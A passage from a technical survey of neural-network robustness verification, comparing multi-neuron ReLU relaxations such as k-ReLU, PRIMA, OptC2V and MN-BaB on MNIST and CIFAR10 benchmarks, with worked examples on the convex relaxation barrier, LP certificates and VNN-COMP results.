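|---|---|---|---|---|
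| Triangles only | no | nothing | 21 | 2.6 |
| Triples, n_s = 10, s = 1 | no | nothing | 26 | 5.8 |
| Triples, n_s = 20, s = 1 | no | nothing | 28 | 6.5 |
| Triples, n_s = 20, s = 2 | no | nothing | 28 | 67.8 |
| Groups of four, n_s = 20, s = 1 | no | nothing | 28 | 54.1 |
| Triples, n_s = 100, s = 1 | no | nothing | 28 | 16.6 |
| Triangles only | no | 30 neurons in one layer | 23 | 4.6 |
| Triples, n_s = 100, s = 1 | no | 30 neurons in one layer | 30 | 42.0 |
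| Triples, n_s = 100, s = 1 | no | last two layers | 35 | 117.4 |
| Triangles only | LP | nothing | 27 | 24.2 |
| Triples, n_s = 100, s = 1 | LP | nothing | 45 | 99.4 |
| Triples, n_s = 100, s = 1 | LP and MILP | nothing | 54 | 115.2 |
| Triples, n_s = 100, s = 1 | LP and MILP | last two layers | 60 | 189.2 |

Without other refinements, neither the extra overlap nor the larger groups mentioned earlier raise the count above 28, though they make the verifier ten and eight times slower, respectively. So the remaining proofs probably did not fail for lack of joint constraints.

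Refined bounds change the picture. Starting from triangles, triples alone add 7 proofs and LP refinement alone adds 6, but the two together add 24. Using a MILP for the second layer's bounds adds another 9 for only 16 more seconds per image. (The earlier comparison of exact and approximate hulls counted 55 proofs with refinement instead of 54. Time limits could explain a difference of one image.)

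The study did not test larger groups or more overlap with refined bounds, so either might still help in that case. In the WraLU tests on a different MNIST network, more overlap led to more proofs. The study's best setting still leaves 30 of the 90 images without a proof or a counterexample.

### Why tighter inputs matter more than larger groups

A joint hull can only be as tight as the input polytope P from which the verifier computes it. For example, the second layer of the toy network computes z₁ = y₁ + y₂ − 1 and z₂ = y₁ − y₂, and its ReLUs output v₁ and v₂. DeepPoly's upper bound on z₁ is 2, although the true maximum is 1.

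The layer has only these two neurons, so a group of two covers all of it. Over DeepPoly's P, their exact joint hull contains the point z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, v₁ = 4/3, although the true output at z₁ = 1 is 1. This point is a weighted average of two true input-output pairs, one at (z₁, z₂) = (−1, 0) with v₁ = 0 and weight 1/3, and one at (2, 0) with v₁ = 2 and weight 2/3. The separate triangle for z₁ also gives 4/3, and no larger group exists that could remove the error.

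Adding the first layer's joint constraint to the LP limits z₁ to at most 1, but it doesn't change the second layer's hull, which still extends to z₁ = 2. The bound on v₁ therefore stays at 4/3. To refine it, the verifier maximises z₁ over the first layer's relaxation, gets 1, and recomputes the second layer's hull for z₁ between −1 and 1. The hull's upper constraint becomes v₁ ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2, and the bound on v₁ drops to the exact value of 1.

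With only triangles in the first layer, maximising z₁ would have given 2 again, because triangles allow y₁ + y₂ = 3. So refinement gains nothing here without the joint constraint, which improves the bound on v₁ only when combined with refinement. This is consistent with the parameter study, where using both added almost twice as many proofs as the sum of their separate gains.

Refinement can also remove a neuron from the problem by showing that it is stable. If the second layer computed y₁ + y₂ − 2.5, the triangle relaxation would give an upper bound of 0.5 and leave the neuron unstable. The joint constraint would lower the bound to −0.5, so the neuron would be stable and its output would be exactly 0.

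### Where the time goes

Computing the joint constraints takes about half of PRIMA's running time on 5×100 but only 7% on CIFAR10 ConvSmall, which has almost ten times as many neurons. If this step took no time, PRIMA would be about twice as fast on 5×100 and about 8% faster on ConvSmall.

Hull computation takes a smaller share of the runtime in larger networks because the size of each hull problem depends on the group of ReLUs, while the LP covers the whole network. A larger network adds variables and constraints to every LP. It also slows the computation of the octahedral bounds, since back-substitution has to pass through more neurons. Bound refinement and exact encoding further increase the solver's share of the runtime.

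Müller and colleagues identify their CPU-based LP solver as the main bottleneck on large networks. They suggest combining PRIMA's constraints with the GPU-based solver of β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN. β-CROWN improves the bounds of all neurons in all layers at once, which PRIMA's current solver is too slow to do in practice.

### Rounding errors and exact checks

A proof depends on the sign of a minimum that the solver computes with rounded numbers. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues warn in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima* that LP solvers sometimes miss the optimum without indicating any failure. A computed minimum that is too high could lead to a false proof.

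There is a cheap way to check the answer. Besides the optimum, an LP solver returns a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how much that constraint contributes to the bound. Suppose the LP minimises c·v subject to Av ≥ b, and each variable vᵢ lies between known bounds lᵢ and uᵢ. Take any multipliers λ ≥ 0 and let r = c − Aᵀλ. Then

c·v = λ·(Av) + r·v ≥ λ·b + Σ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ).

The right-hand side is a valid lower bound for any non-negative λ, so small errors in the solver's multipliers weaken the bound slightly but don't invalidate it. The check needs exact fractions or interval arithmetic, which rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. This method suits neural network verification well because the verifier already has bounds for every variable.

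For a maximum, the same argument works with the signs reversed. In the two-input network, the joint constraint is equivalent to y₁ + y₂ − a ≤ 1. With the exact multiplier of 1,

y₁ + 2y₂ = (y₁ + y₂ − a) + y₂ + a ≤ 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

If the solver returns 0.99 instead, the remainder changes slightly:

y₁ + 2y₂ = 0.99(y₁ + y₂ − a) + 0.01y₁ + 1.01y₂ + 0.99a ≤ 0.99 + 0.02 + 2.02 + 0.99 = 4.02.

This proves x₇ ≤ 4.1 but not x₇ ≤ 4. A small error in the multipliers therefore matters only when the property holds by a very narrow margin.

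Gokavarapu packages such an argument as a certificate, a list of non-negative multipliers that a separate program can check with exact fractions. The program confirms that the weighted left-hand sides of the constraints add up to exactly the expression being bounded, and that the weighted right-hand sides add up to no more than the claimed bound. In the example, the multipliers are 0.99 for the joint constraint and 0.01, 1.01 and 0.99 for the upper bounds on y₁, y₂ and a. The check does not depend on the solver that produced them being correct. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* gives another way to repair approximate multipliers, by projecting and shifting them until they satisfy the conditions exactly. This was faster than solving a sequence of LPs in exact arithmetic.

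Steps that split the problem into cases need longer certificates. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes these certificates as trees that follow the verifier's search. Each leaf has a list of multipliers that shows its case is impossible. A counterexample needs no such certificate, since anyone can check it by running the network on it.

The checking formula is easy to get wrong. Guilbeau and colleagues found sign errors in the 2004 paper that introduced the method. More than 30 later papers had cited that paper without reporting the errors. On a test problem with a true minimum of −18,000, the misprinted formula gave a lower bound of about −3,023, which is invalid because it is above the minimum. The corrected formula gave a valid bound of −18,963.

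Checking the LP's answer also doesn't check its constraints. A rounding error in an interval, an octahedral bound or a hull inequality could exclude values the network can produce, and the LP's bound might then not hold for the network. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* explains that GPUPoly guards against this in its own part of the computation by replacing each coefficient with an interval and rounding outwards. GPUPoly also allows for rounding in the network itself, whose sums can depend on the order of addition. These precautions double memory use and more than double the number of arithmetic operations. Müller and colleagues use GPUPoly for the input bounds on convolutional networks, but they describe no comparable safeguard for the LPs and MILPs, which they solve with the commercial solver Gurobi.

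*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents efficient techniques that exploit such errors to find inputs that expose false guarantees from two verifiers. Using larger groups or tighter hulls does not protect against this.

### Failures that no grouping can cure

Mao and colleagues prove that even a verifier that used exact arithmetic and could compute any convex hull could not prove some true properties. They call this limit the universal convex barrier.

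Their proof uses a network with a single input x in [−1, 1]. Its first layer computes

y₁ = max(0, x + 1) and y₂ = max(0, x).

The first ReLU is stable, so y₁ = x + 1. As x goes from −1 to 1, the point (y₁, y₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

f = 2T|y₁ − 1| + 2T|y₂ − 0.5|,

where T is any positive number. The true minimum of f is T, which it reaches for every x from 0 to 0.5. But the point (1, 0.5) is halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 1), so every convex relaxation of the first layer must include it, and there f = 0. A method that relaxes one layer at a time carries this point into the next layer and cannot give a lower bound above 0. The error is at least T, and T can be as large as we like. The first layer has only one unstable neuron, so there is nothing to group.

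Relaxing several layers together helps with this network but not in general. Mao and colleagues count affine and ReLU layers separately, so the network has five layers. Suppose a relaxation computes exact hulls for any run of adjacent layers up to 90% of the network's depth. Inserting 55 layers that pass y₁ and y₂ on unchanged gives a 60-layer network that computes the same function. The relaxation can cover at most 54 adjacent layers at once, so it cannot jointly cover layers on both sides of the inserted block, and it still contains the point (1, 0.5).

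The general theorem covers any fixed share of the layers below 100%, any input polytope with more than one point, and any error T. For each combination, some ReLU network has a bound that is wrong by at least T. The result also holds for non-polynomial activation functions such as Sigmoid and Tanh, and for error measured relative to the true output range.

In this theorem, the relaxation is chosen first, and the network is then built so that the relaxation can't give exact bounds for it. For any one network, a joint hull of all its layers gives exact bounds, though computing that hull is as hard as the original problem. The theorem doesn't establish how often this limit affects real networks, or whether it explains any of the 30 undecided images in the parameter study. On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues argue that the result is a reason not to give up more speed for precision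 than current methods do. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a worst case, given that triples and refined bounds more than doubled the number of proofs on 5×100.

Mao and colleagues give two ways around the barrier. One is to add ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged but make it easier to bound. Their construction copies the network's d inputs through every hidden layer, with d extra neurons per layer. The printed proof does not work, however. In the example above, y₁ − 1 is already a copy of x, and the relaxation still includes the point where f = 0. The theorem only states that a suitable equivalent network exists for a given input region, and this is true for a simpler reason. If m and M are the true minimum and maximum of f over the region, then

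g = M − max(0, M − m − max(0, f − m))

equals f there, and even interval arithmetic shows that g lies between m and M. But building g requires m and M, which are what the verifier is trying to find.

The other way is to split the input region. In the example, cutting [−1, 1] at x = 0 is enough. On each half, the points (y₁, y₂) form a line segment, which is its own convex hull, and the lower bound is exactly T. In general, optimal layer-by-layer hulls give exact bounds if every part of the region remains a convex polytope as it passes through the network. Splitting by the sign of every ReLU input always achieves this, but far fewer parts are often enough.

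Branch and bound and the MILP steps in PRIMA's cascade work by the same principle, so the barrier doesn't apply to them. Tighter relaxations can reduce the number of cases. For the maximum of d numbers in [0, 1], Mao and colleagues show that a multi-neuron relaxation that includes stable neurons needs no splits. They count 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases for branch and bound with single-neuron relaxations, but this assumes that it splits the first ReLU first. If it starts with the last one, d cases are enough, because each split leaves one case in which the output is one of the inputs.

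Fewer cases do not guarantee a faster verifier, because each case takes longer to solve. According to Mao and colleagues, Ferrari and colleagues got the best overall performance in 2022 by applying multi-neuron relaxations before branching.

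## Precision and runtime on the standard benchmarks

In 2019, Singh and colleagues tested k-ReLU on nine networks, six that classify MNIST digits and three that classify CIFAR10 photographs. Later papers reused these networks, so we can compare several verifiers on the same images.

### How to read the counts

For each network, Singh and colleagues took the first 1,000 test images and dropped those that the network misclassifies. They reported how many of the remaining images they proved robust and the average time per remaining image. That average includes easy images that DeepPoly settles almost at once, so a hard image takes longer than the average.

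The number of images that can be verified as robust is at most the number classified correctly minus the number with known counterexamples. For example, the 5×100 network classifies 960 images correctly, and attacks succeed on 118 of them, so at most 842 can be verified. The true maximum may be lower because an attack can miss a counterexample.

The names of the fully connected networks differ between papers. Singh and colleagues called one network 6×100, but it has only five hidden layers, so Müller and colleagues renamed it 5×100. They also renamed 9×100, 6×200 and 9×200 to 8×100, 5×200 and 8×200. Tang and colleagues kept the old names in their tests of FaGMR, so their 9×100 is the 8×100 below.

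### What joint constraints added in 2019

Singh and colleagues compared kPoly with DeepPoly and with RefineZono, a verifier that starts from a different fast analysis and tightens its results with LP and MILP solvers. kPoly proved the most images on all nine networks. On 5×100 it proved 441, compared with 312 for RefineZono and 160 for DeepPoly. kPoly and RefineZono both needed about 310 seconds per image there, so kPoly's lead did not come from extra solver time. kPoly was faster than RefineZono on eight of the nine networks. (The paper's text claims all nine, but its table gives 91 seconds for kPoly and 27 for RefineZono on the residual network.)

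Part of this lead comes from DeepPoly, which kPoly uses as its starting point. On three convolutional networks, DeepPoly alone proved robustness for more images than RefineZono did. Comparing kPoly at different values of k better isolates the effect of the joint constraints. Singh and colleagues made this comparison for one box of images with ε = 0.015 on the 8×200 network, measuring the volume of the box that contains all possible output scores. The output box has ten dimensions, one per digit, so the tenth root of its volume gives a typical side length.

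| k | Volume of the output box | Typical side length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 29 |
| 2 | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁵ | 3.5 |

Relaxing ReLUs jointly in pairs, rather than separately with triangles, shrinks the typical range of a score by a factor of five, and moving from pairs to triples shrinks it by another factor of 1.7. The effect is this large partly because tighter bounds in one layer also tighten the relaxations in the next. A robustness proof needs bounds on differences between scores, so narrower ranges for individual scores do not translate directly into proofs.

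The earlier comparison on MNIST ConvSmall measures the number of images proved robust instead. Joint constraints raised kPoly's count from 20 of 100 images to 35, without refined neuron bounds. kPoly took 9 seconds per image with the triangle relaxation and averaged 477 seconds per image with joint constraints on the full test set.

### How OptC2V gets past the barrier

While k-ReLU relates several ReLUs to one another, OptC2V, the verifier from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relates the output of a single ReLU to each individual term of the weighted sum that feeds it.

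Suppose p and q vary independently between 0 and 1, and

y = max(0, p + q − 1).

The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle gives y ≤ (p + q)/2. At p = 1 and q = 0, this allows y = 0.5, although the true output is 0. The inequalities y ≤ p and y ≤ q also hold, because neither p nor q exceeds 1. At this point, y ≤ q gives the exact value of 0. OptC2V can find such inequalities. k-ReLU cannot improve on the triangle here because there is only one ReLU.

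k-ReLU does better in the earlier example where one number x in [−1, 1] feeds two ReLUs. Their outputs are always equal, and the joint hull proves it if the verifier knows that the inputs are equal. OptC2V relaxes each ReLU separately, and each has only one input, so its constraints are just the two triangles and it allows a difference of 0.5.

On the toy network, both approaches give the exact bound y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. OptC2V gets it by adding y₁ ≤ 1 + b and y₂ ≤ 1 − b, which cancels b. However, OptC2V assumes that the values entering the weighted sum fill a box. This is true for pixels but rarely for the outputs of a hidden layer, so OptC2V captures interactions across only one affine layer at a time.

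### Results on the nine networks

The table gives the number of images proved robust, with the average runtime per image in seconds in brackets. "Normal" training ignores robustness. Adversarial training uses examples found by an attack, and provable training uses bounds from a verifier.

| Network | Training | ε | Correct | At most | DeepPoly | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
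| MNIST 5×100 | normal | 0.026 | 960 | 842 | 160 (0.3) | 441 (307) | 429 (137) | 510 (159) |
| MNIST 8×100 | normal | 0.026 | 947 | 820 | 182 (0.4) | 369 (171) | 384 (759) | 428 (301) |
| MNIST 5×200 | normal | 0.015 | 972 | 901 | 292 (0.5) | 574 (187) | 601 (403) | 690 (224) |
| MNIST 8×200 | normal | 0.015 | 950 | 911 | 259 (0.9) | 506 (464) | 528 (3,451) | 612 (395) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | normal | 0.12 | 980 | 733 | 158 (3) | 347 (477) | 436 (55) | 640 (51) |
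| MNIST ConvBig | provable | 0.3 | 929 | 790 | 711 (21) | 736 (40) | 771 (102) | 775 (5.5) |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall | adversarial | 2/255 | 630 | 481 | 359 (4) | 399 (86) | 398 (105) | 458 (16) |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | adversarial | 2/255 | 631 | 550 | 421 (43) | 459 (346) | – | 482 (128) |
| CIFAR10 ResNet | provable | 8/255 | 290 | 248 | 243 (12) | 245 (91) | – | 248 (1.9) |

The DeepPoly results come from Singh et al., and Müller et al. compiled the rest. They used published results for OptC2V because its code was not public, and those results do not cover the last two networks. The times come from different computers, and PRIMA also used a GPU for its initial bounds on convolutional networks, so small differences in time mean little.

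PRIMA proved robustness for the most images on every network. On the five normally trained networks, it led the better of kPoly and OptC2V by 44 to 204 images. (The text of the PRIMA paper gives the largest lead as 201, but the counts in its table are 640 and 436, a difference of 204.) PRIMA was also usually faster, although kPoly was faster on the 8×100 and 5×200 networks.

All the methods that go beyond the barrier are slower than DeepPoly. On 5×100, DeepPoly takes about five minutes for all 960 images, while PRIMA takes 42 hours. PRIMA verifies 350 more images than DeepPoly, which is about seven minutes for each additional image.

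Better hulls and more groups probably account for only part of PRIMA's lead over kPoly. Unlike kPoly, PRIMA also encodes some neurons in the last layers of convolutional networks exactly. In the parameter study on 5×100, encoding the last two layers exactly raised the count from 28 to 35 when PRIMA already used joint constraints. Müller and colleagues do not separate these effects for MNIST ConvSmall, where the count rose from 347 to 640.

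### Why training matters so much

The gains are much smaller on the provably trained networks. PRIMA proved 64 more images than DeepPoly on MNIST ConvBig and only five more on the residual network, mainly because DeepPoly had left few images to prove, as the next table shows.

| Network | Undecided after DeepPoly | Proved by PRIMA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 682 | 350 | 51% |
| MNIST 8×100 | 638 | 246 | 39% |
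| MNIST 5×200 | 609 | 398 | 65% |
| MNIST 8×200 | 652 | 353 | 54% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 575 | 482 | 84% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 79 | 64 | 81% |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall | 122 | 99 | 81% |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 129 | 61 | 47% |
| CIFAR10 ResNet | 5 | 5 | 100% |

PRIMA proved a large share of the undecided images on networks with every kind of training, though on the provably trained networks that share was only a few images.

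Provable training leaves so few undecided images because it optimizes a network for tight bounds under a simple relaxation. Training can tighten these bounds by making neurons stable or narrowing their input intervals, which shrinks the triangles. Normal training doesn't optimize for either. Conversely, the ReluSplitter benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues included in the 2026 verification competition, makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons.

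Networks that are easy to verify have often been less accurate. The residual network in the table classifies only 290 of 1,000 images correctly, and Müller and colleagues consider normally trained networks more relevant for this reason. Provable training has improved since then. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR10 network that classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% of the test images robust at ε = 2/255. The older CIFAR10 ConvBig classified 63.1% correctly, and PRIMA proved 48.2% robust at the same ε.

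Proofs for the newer networks can still be hard. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 6.6% of the images for this network and 14.3% for a wider version, so provable training no longer guarantees that a simple relaxation will be enough.

### PRIMA and β-CROWN

Müller and colleagues also compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, which combines per-neuron relaxations with branch and bound and runs entirely on a GPU. They used 100 correctly classified CIFAR10 images and two networks from earlier work, with ε = 2/255.

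| Network | Neurons | At most | β-CROWN | Seconds | PRIMA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix | 6,244 | 68 | 43 | 209 | 57 | 53 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 81 | 46 | 234 | 43 | 260 |

On the smaller network, PRIMA verified 14 more images than β-CROWN in a quarter of the time. On the larger one, β-CROWN verified three more images and was slightly faster. Müller and colleagues attribute this reversal to hardware, since PRIMA's LP solver runs on the CPU and is its bottleneck on large networks. A lead of three images in 100 is too small to rank the two methods, but the times suggest that PRIMA scales less well.

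The comparison covers only these two networks because Müller and colleagues could not run the public version of β-CROWN on the nine standard ones without soundness problems.

### Smooth activations and a steering network

On eight MNIST networks with Sigmoid or Tanh activations, PRIMA proved 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. On the 9×100 Tanh network, the count rose from 18 to 52 and the time per image from 0.4 to 186 seconds. Müller and colleagues chose ε so that DeepPoly proved fewer than half of the images, which left plenty of room for improvement.

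The PRIMA paper also tests a steering network with about 107,000 neurons, which predicts a steering angle from a camera image. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, an attack could raise the average steering error to 11.5 degrees. GPUPoly proved an upper bound of 18.4 degrees on this average, and PRIMA lowered the bound to 17.1. This closes about a fifth of the gap between the attack's result and GPUPoly's bound, but PRIMA took 240 seconds per image and GPUPoly took 2.4.

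### Joint constraints on a GPU

PRIMA's joint constraints can be used without its slow LP solver. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) puts them into MN-BaB, a verifier that runs on a GPU. MN-BaB gives each joint constraint a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and adds the weighted constraint to the expression before DeepPoly's back-substitution.

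The toy network shows how this works. Its joint constraint is 2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, so for any γ ≥ 0,

y₁ + y₂ ≤ y₁ + y₂ + γ(2 − 2y₁ − 2y₂ + x₁ + x₂).

Back-substitution then bounds the right-hand side, using x₁ + x₂ = 2a:

- With γ = 0, the joint constraint has no effect, and the bound is a + 2 ≤ 3.
- With γ = 0.25, half of y₁ + y₂ cancels, and the bound is a + 1.5 ≤ 2.5.
- With γ = 0.5, all of y₁ + y₂ cancels, and the bound is a + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact.

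Any non-negative values of the multipliers γ give a valid bound, so MN-BaB can improve them by gradient ascent and stop at any time. GPUs are well suited to this computation. If the bound is still too loose, MN-BaB uses branch and bound.

MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose which neuron to split. A constraint with a large multiplier strongly influences the current bound, and splitting one of its neurons makes that neuron's behaviour exact. MN-BaB scores each neuron by how strongly it appears in such constraints and also accounts for how long the next calculation would take.

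Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with β-CROWN and with ERAN, the software that contains PRIMA. ERAN used a partial MILP encoding. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust, with seconds per image in brackets. The residual networks here are more accurate than the earlier one, and their results cover only 100 images.

| Network | At most | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
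| MNIST ConvSmall | 73.2 | 73.2 (38) | 71.6 (46) | 70.3 (26) |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall | 48.1 | 47.2 (54) | 46.3 (18) | 45.8 (18) |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 55.0 | 48.2 (128) | 50.3 (55) | 51.5 (37) |
| CIFAR10 ResNet6-A | 75 | 45 (115) | 52 (263) | 55 (171) |
| CIFAR10 ResNet6-B | 71 | 66 (49) | 67 (106) | 67 (38) |
| CIFAR10 ResNet8-A | 70 | 11 (363) | 18 (497) | 23 (371) |

ERAN verified all 732 images without a known counterexample on MNIST ConvSmall and all 786 on MNIST ConvBig, so no image remained undecided on either network. These networks are therefore of little use for measuring further progress. ERAN lost its advantage on the larger networks, where the MILP encoding became too slow. Even MN-BaB left most of the undecided images on ResNet8-A without a proof.

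To see how much the joint constraints contributed, Ferrari and colleagues switched parts of MN-BaB off on ResNet6-A:

| Joint constraints | Splitting rule | Proved | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no splitting | 30 | 0.4 |
| yes | no splitting | 39 | 13 |
| no | standard, adjusted for cost | 46 | 219 |
| yes | standard, adjusted for cost | 48 | 203 |
| yes | based on the multipliers, adjusted for cost | 55 | 171 |

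Joint constraints added nine proofs without splitting but only two with the standard splitting rule, because splitting can remove much of the same relaxation error. Using the multipliers to choose the splits added another seven. On ResNet6-B, which has the same architecture but stronger regularisation, joint constraints and the multiplier-based rule together raised the number of proofs from 63 to 67.

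Joint constraints changed the number of cases in MN-BaB more than the number of proofs. With them, MN-BaB needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer cases to reach the same bound. Average running times fell much less, because each case took longer and many hard images still reached the time limit.

### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), state-of-the-art verifiers now relax each neuron separately, rather than several jointly, and then use branch and bound. Each unstable ReLU has one linear upper bound and a lower bound y ≥ αx, where the verifier can adjust α between 0 and 1. Bound propagation is fast enough on a GPU to process many cases at once.

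This approach still uses some constraints on several neurons. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every exact solution satisfies but that exclude part of the relaxation. PRIMA's joint constraints also fit this definition. GCP-CROWN, introduced in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), brought cutting planes into α,β-CROWN. It takes them from a MILP solver, so it needs no grouping rule and computes no convex hulls. The paper presents GCP-CROWN as the first bound-propagation method to support general cutting planes, although Ferrari and colleagues had explained a few months earlier how to use multipliers to add any linear constraint on the neurons.

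α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). That year the α,β-CROWN team added a technique called Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of the input region that it has already settled and tightens the bounds in intermediate layers. On one group of control problems, it cut the problem size and the running time by more than half.

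The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. The best verifier on each benchmark received 100 points, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table lists the top four verifiers and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

| Place | Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
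| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple runs an attack and then tries per-neuron bounds without splitting. It found most of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but only about a quarter as many proofs. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, so α,β-CROWN's splitting and cutting planes do not account for the whole difference.

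The top eight verifiers all ran on machines with a GPU. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, combines bound propagation with a MILP solver and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. Neither ERAN nor MN-BaB entered in 2025 or 2026, and in 2026 no team mentioned k-ReLU or PRIMA constraints when describing its verifier.

Research on joint relaxations has continued outside the competition. WraAct verified more samples than PRIMA, and Shmuel and Katz enabled Marabou to solve more problems by jointly relaxing only two or three neurons.

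VNN-COMP ranks complete verifiers, which differ in their attacks, splitting rules and hardware use as well as in their relaxations, so we can't tell from the rankings whether PRIMA's constraints would still improve α,β-CROWN. The most relevant tests are those by Ferrari and colleagues, but they date from 2022, before α,β-CROWN gained its cutting planes and Clip-and-Verify.
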